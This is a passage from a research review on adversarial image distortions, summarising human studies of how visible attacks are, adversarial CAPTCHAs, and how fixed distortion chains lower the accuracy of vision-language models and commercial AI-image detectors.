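Another test in the same paper compared four attacks at the same L∞ limit of 16 levels. Ten participants saw ten images from each attack, believed that half of the 40 were clean, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because every image was altered and the participants had to pick exactly half. They show that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

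The placement and pattern of a distortion can affect its visibility as much as its strength does. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses the location and colours of an adversarial patch to make it hard to see. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared patched images with clean ones and picked out the patched image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for patches from a version of projected gradient descent. This gives some support to using agents that choose where to distort, although the attack in the study was not a filter agent.

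These studies are all small. Failing to find a difference among ten or twenty people doesn't establish that an attack is imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, criticises earlier work on attacks without a distance limit for lacking statistically significant results. It gives guidelines for the number of participants and for equivalence bounds, which set in advance how small the difference between the ratings of altered and real images must be for researchers to treat them as the same.

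*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested how natural altered pictures look by showing 598 online workers an altered and an original picture together for three seconds and asking which was more realistic. Workers chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for an attack that recolours pictures and 43.3% for one that changes their texture, compared with the 50% expected if the two looked equally realistic. The test doesn't show that the changes go unnoticed, because workers may notice that the colours differ and still be unable to say which picture is real.

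### Still recognisable: adversarial CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA can look heavily altered as long as people can solve it. In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested usability with 125 volunteers, about 90% of whom used smartphones. Each volunteer typed ordinary and adversarial strings of digits, then matched photographs of the same kind of object.

| Task | Solved, ordinary | Solved, adversarial |
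|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| Matching photographs | 80.0% | 79.2% to 81.6% |

The range in the last row covers five levels of distortion, and more distortion did not make the photographs harder to match. In the feedback on the digit puzzles, 67% of the volunteers found the adversarial and ordinary puzzles equally difficult, 19% found the adversarial ones harder and 14% found the ordinary ones harder.

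The volunteers took an average of 19.7 seconds to match ordinary photographs and only 11.5 to 15.3 seconds to match the adversarial ones. They always solved the ordinary puzzles first, and Shi and colleagues suggest familiarity with the task as one reason for the faster times. Practice may therefore have hidden some of the added difficulty of the adversarial images.

The effect on machines was much larger. A recognition program solved 95.9% of the ordinary four-digit puzzles and none of the adversarial ones. After retraining on adversarial examples, it solved 28.4% of puzzles made with the method used in the volunteer test. This rose to 48.6% when its training also included examples made with the same network as the puzzles. Errors compound across the four digits, so a program that reads each digit correctly half the time will read all four correctly only 6.25% of the time.

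Jabary and colleagues make more visible changes, covering pictures with semi-transparent patterns of circles, diamonds, squares or a knitted mesh, modelled on those of a commercial CAPTCHA service. The patterns are meant to leave the pictures easy for people to recognise. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the patterns are 50% opaque.

| Model | Circles, full size | Diamonds, full size | Circles, 128 pixels | Diamonds, 128 pixels |
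|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 62.1 | 34.4 | 83.2 | 60.6 |
| EVA02 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 70.2 | 55.3 |
| ResNet | 59.9 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 86.9 |
| ViT-H-14 | 49.4 | 7.4 | 85.6 | 32.9 |
| RoBERTa-L | 62.9 | 25.1 | 91.1 | 59.7 |

The abstract's claim that accuracy falls by more than 50 points for all models holds for circles on small pictures, but not for every pattern or for full-size pictures. The small and full-size pictures also come from different image sets, and the full-size test used only pictures that every model had classified correctly beforehand.

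Jabary and colleagues did not test the patterns on people, but they recommend that someone do so. They scored image quality with a weighted average of cosine similarity, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which measures closeness to the original. That is the wrong standard for a CAPTCHA, since a grid can worsen all four scores without making the object harder for people to name. Without human tests, the results show how much worse the models perform but not how large the gap between people and machines is.

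### Fixed distortions on current models and commercial detectors

Newer image models also show little connection between how severe a distortion looks and how many errors it causes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, on 42 distortions at three strengths and seven that are either on or off, such as a vertical flip. The main results are averages across nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't cover the leading commercial models.

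On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the mildest level of glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, so the picture looks as if it is seen through frosted glass.

| Distortion on MMBench | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Brightness reduction, strongest level | 1.6 |
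| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Glass blur, mildest level | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |

Removing the picture altogether lowered scores by an average of 46.7 points, so mild glass blur removed about 17% of the benefit of having a picture. Of the distortions, resampling and elastic warping caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such distortions disturb the small patches into which these models divide an image, while brightness changes leave each patch's layout intact. They did not test this explanation by changing the models' design.

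They conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. But they set the severity levels themselves and did not ask observers to rate them, so "mild" blur and "severe" darkening can't be compared on a common scale of visibility. Glass blur also did more damage at its mildest level than at its strongest. Either the models react to it unusually or its levels don't match how strong it looks. Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of mild distortions lowered the MMBench score by no more than one point.

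Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* tests seven commercial detectors of AI-generated images. The company registered its experiment in February 2026, before publishing the results, and uses them to argue for cryptographic proof of an image's origin. It passed generated images through two fixed chains of ordinary operations, one milder than the other. Both included blur, noise, JPEG compression, rotation, cropping and resampling. The company did not adapt either chain to a detector or to an individual image.

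The detection rates of the three best detectors fell from 98% to 36%, from 90% to 11% and from 90% to 13%. The starting rates differ from the three detectors' averages over all five image generators, which were between 81% and 95%, so these figures probably cover only some of the images. Even the milder chain made nearly all the detectors too unreliable to use on one generator's images, but the best detector remained usable on another's after the stronger chain. The company had chosen these two generators because their images were the hardest to detect before processing.

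Succinct Labs had predicted that, for every type of image, at least one combination of generator and chain would lower the average score from all seven detectors. This held for seven of the eight types. The exception was pictures with added car damage, for which one detector's scores rose, although it had initially detected only 2% of them.

The experiment processed the generated images but not the real photographs. A detector's owner might respond by lowering the score at which it flags a picture, but the results don't show how many processed photographs the detector would then flag by mistake. The company measured the effect on detectors but not on viewers, so its results cannot show how much the images visibly changed for each detection lost.

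### What fixed distortions leave out

A fixed distortion applies the same setting to every image, whereas a tuned attack can pick a different setting for each one. Write $s(x,\theta)$ for an attack's result on image $x$, equal to 1 if setting $\theta$ causes an error and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_\theta s(x,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x,\theta)\big].$$

A perfect search, which finds a successful setting for each image whenever one exists, does at least as well as the best fixed setting, and the gap between their success rates can be large or zero. Suppose each of ten settings fools a classifier on 10% of images. If each setting fools it on a different 10%, a perfect search succeeds on every image. If they all fool it on the same 10%, searching gains nothing. The average loss of accuracy is the same in both cases, so a benchmark would have to report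 which images each setting affects to distinguish them.

The strongest brightness change in *VLM-RobustBench* may therefore be a poor guide to how useful brightness changes are in an attack. Using a different shift for each picture could cause more errors, and tuning could find weaker settings that fool the same classifier with less visible change. However, a pipeline tuned against one detector may fail on the next, whereas an untuned chain that lowers the scores of several detectors has already shown some ability to transfer.
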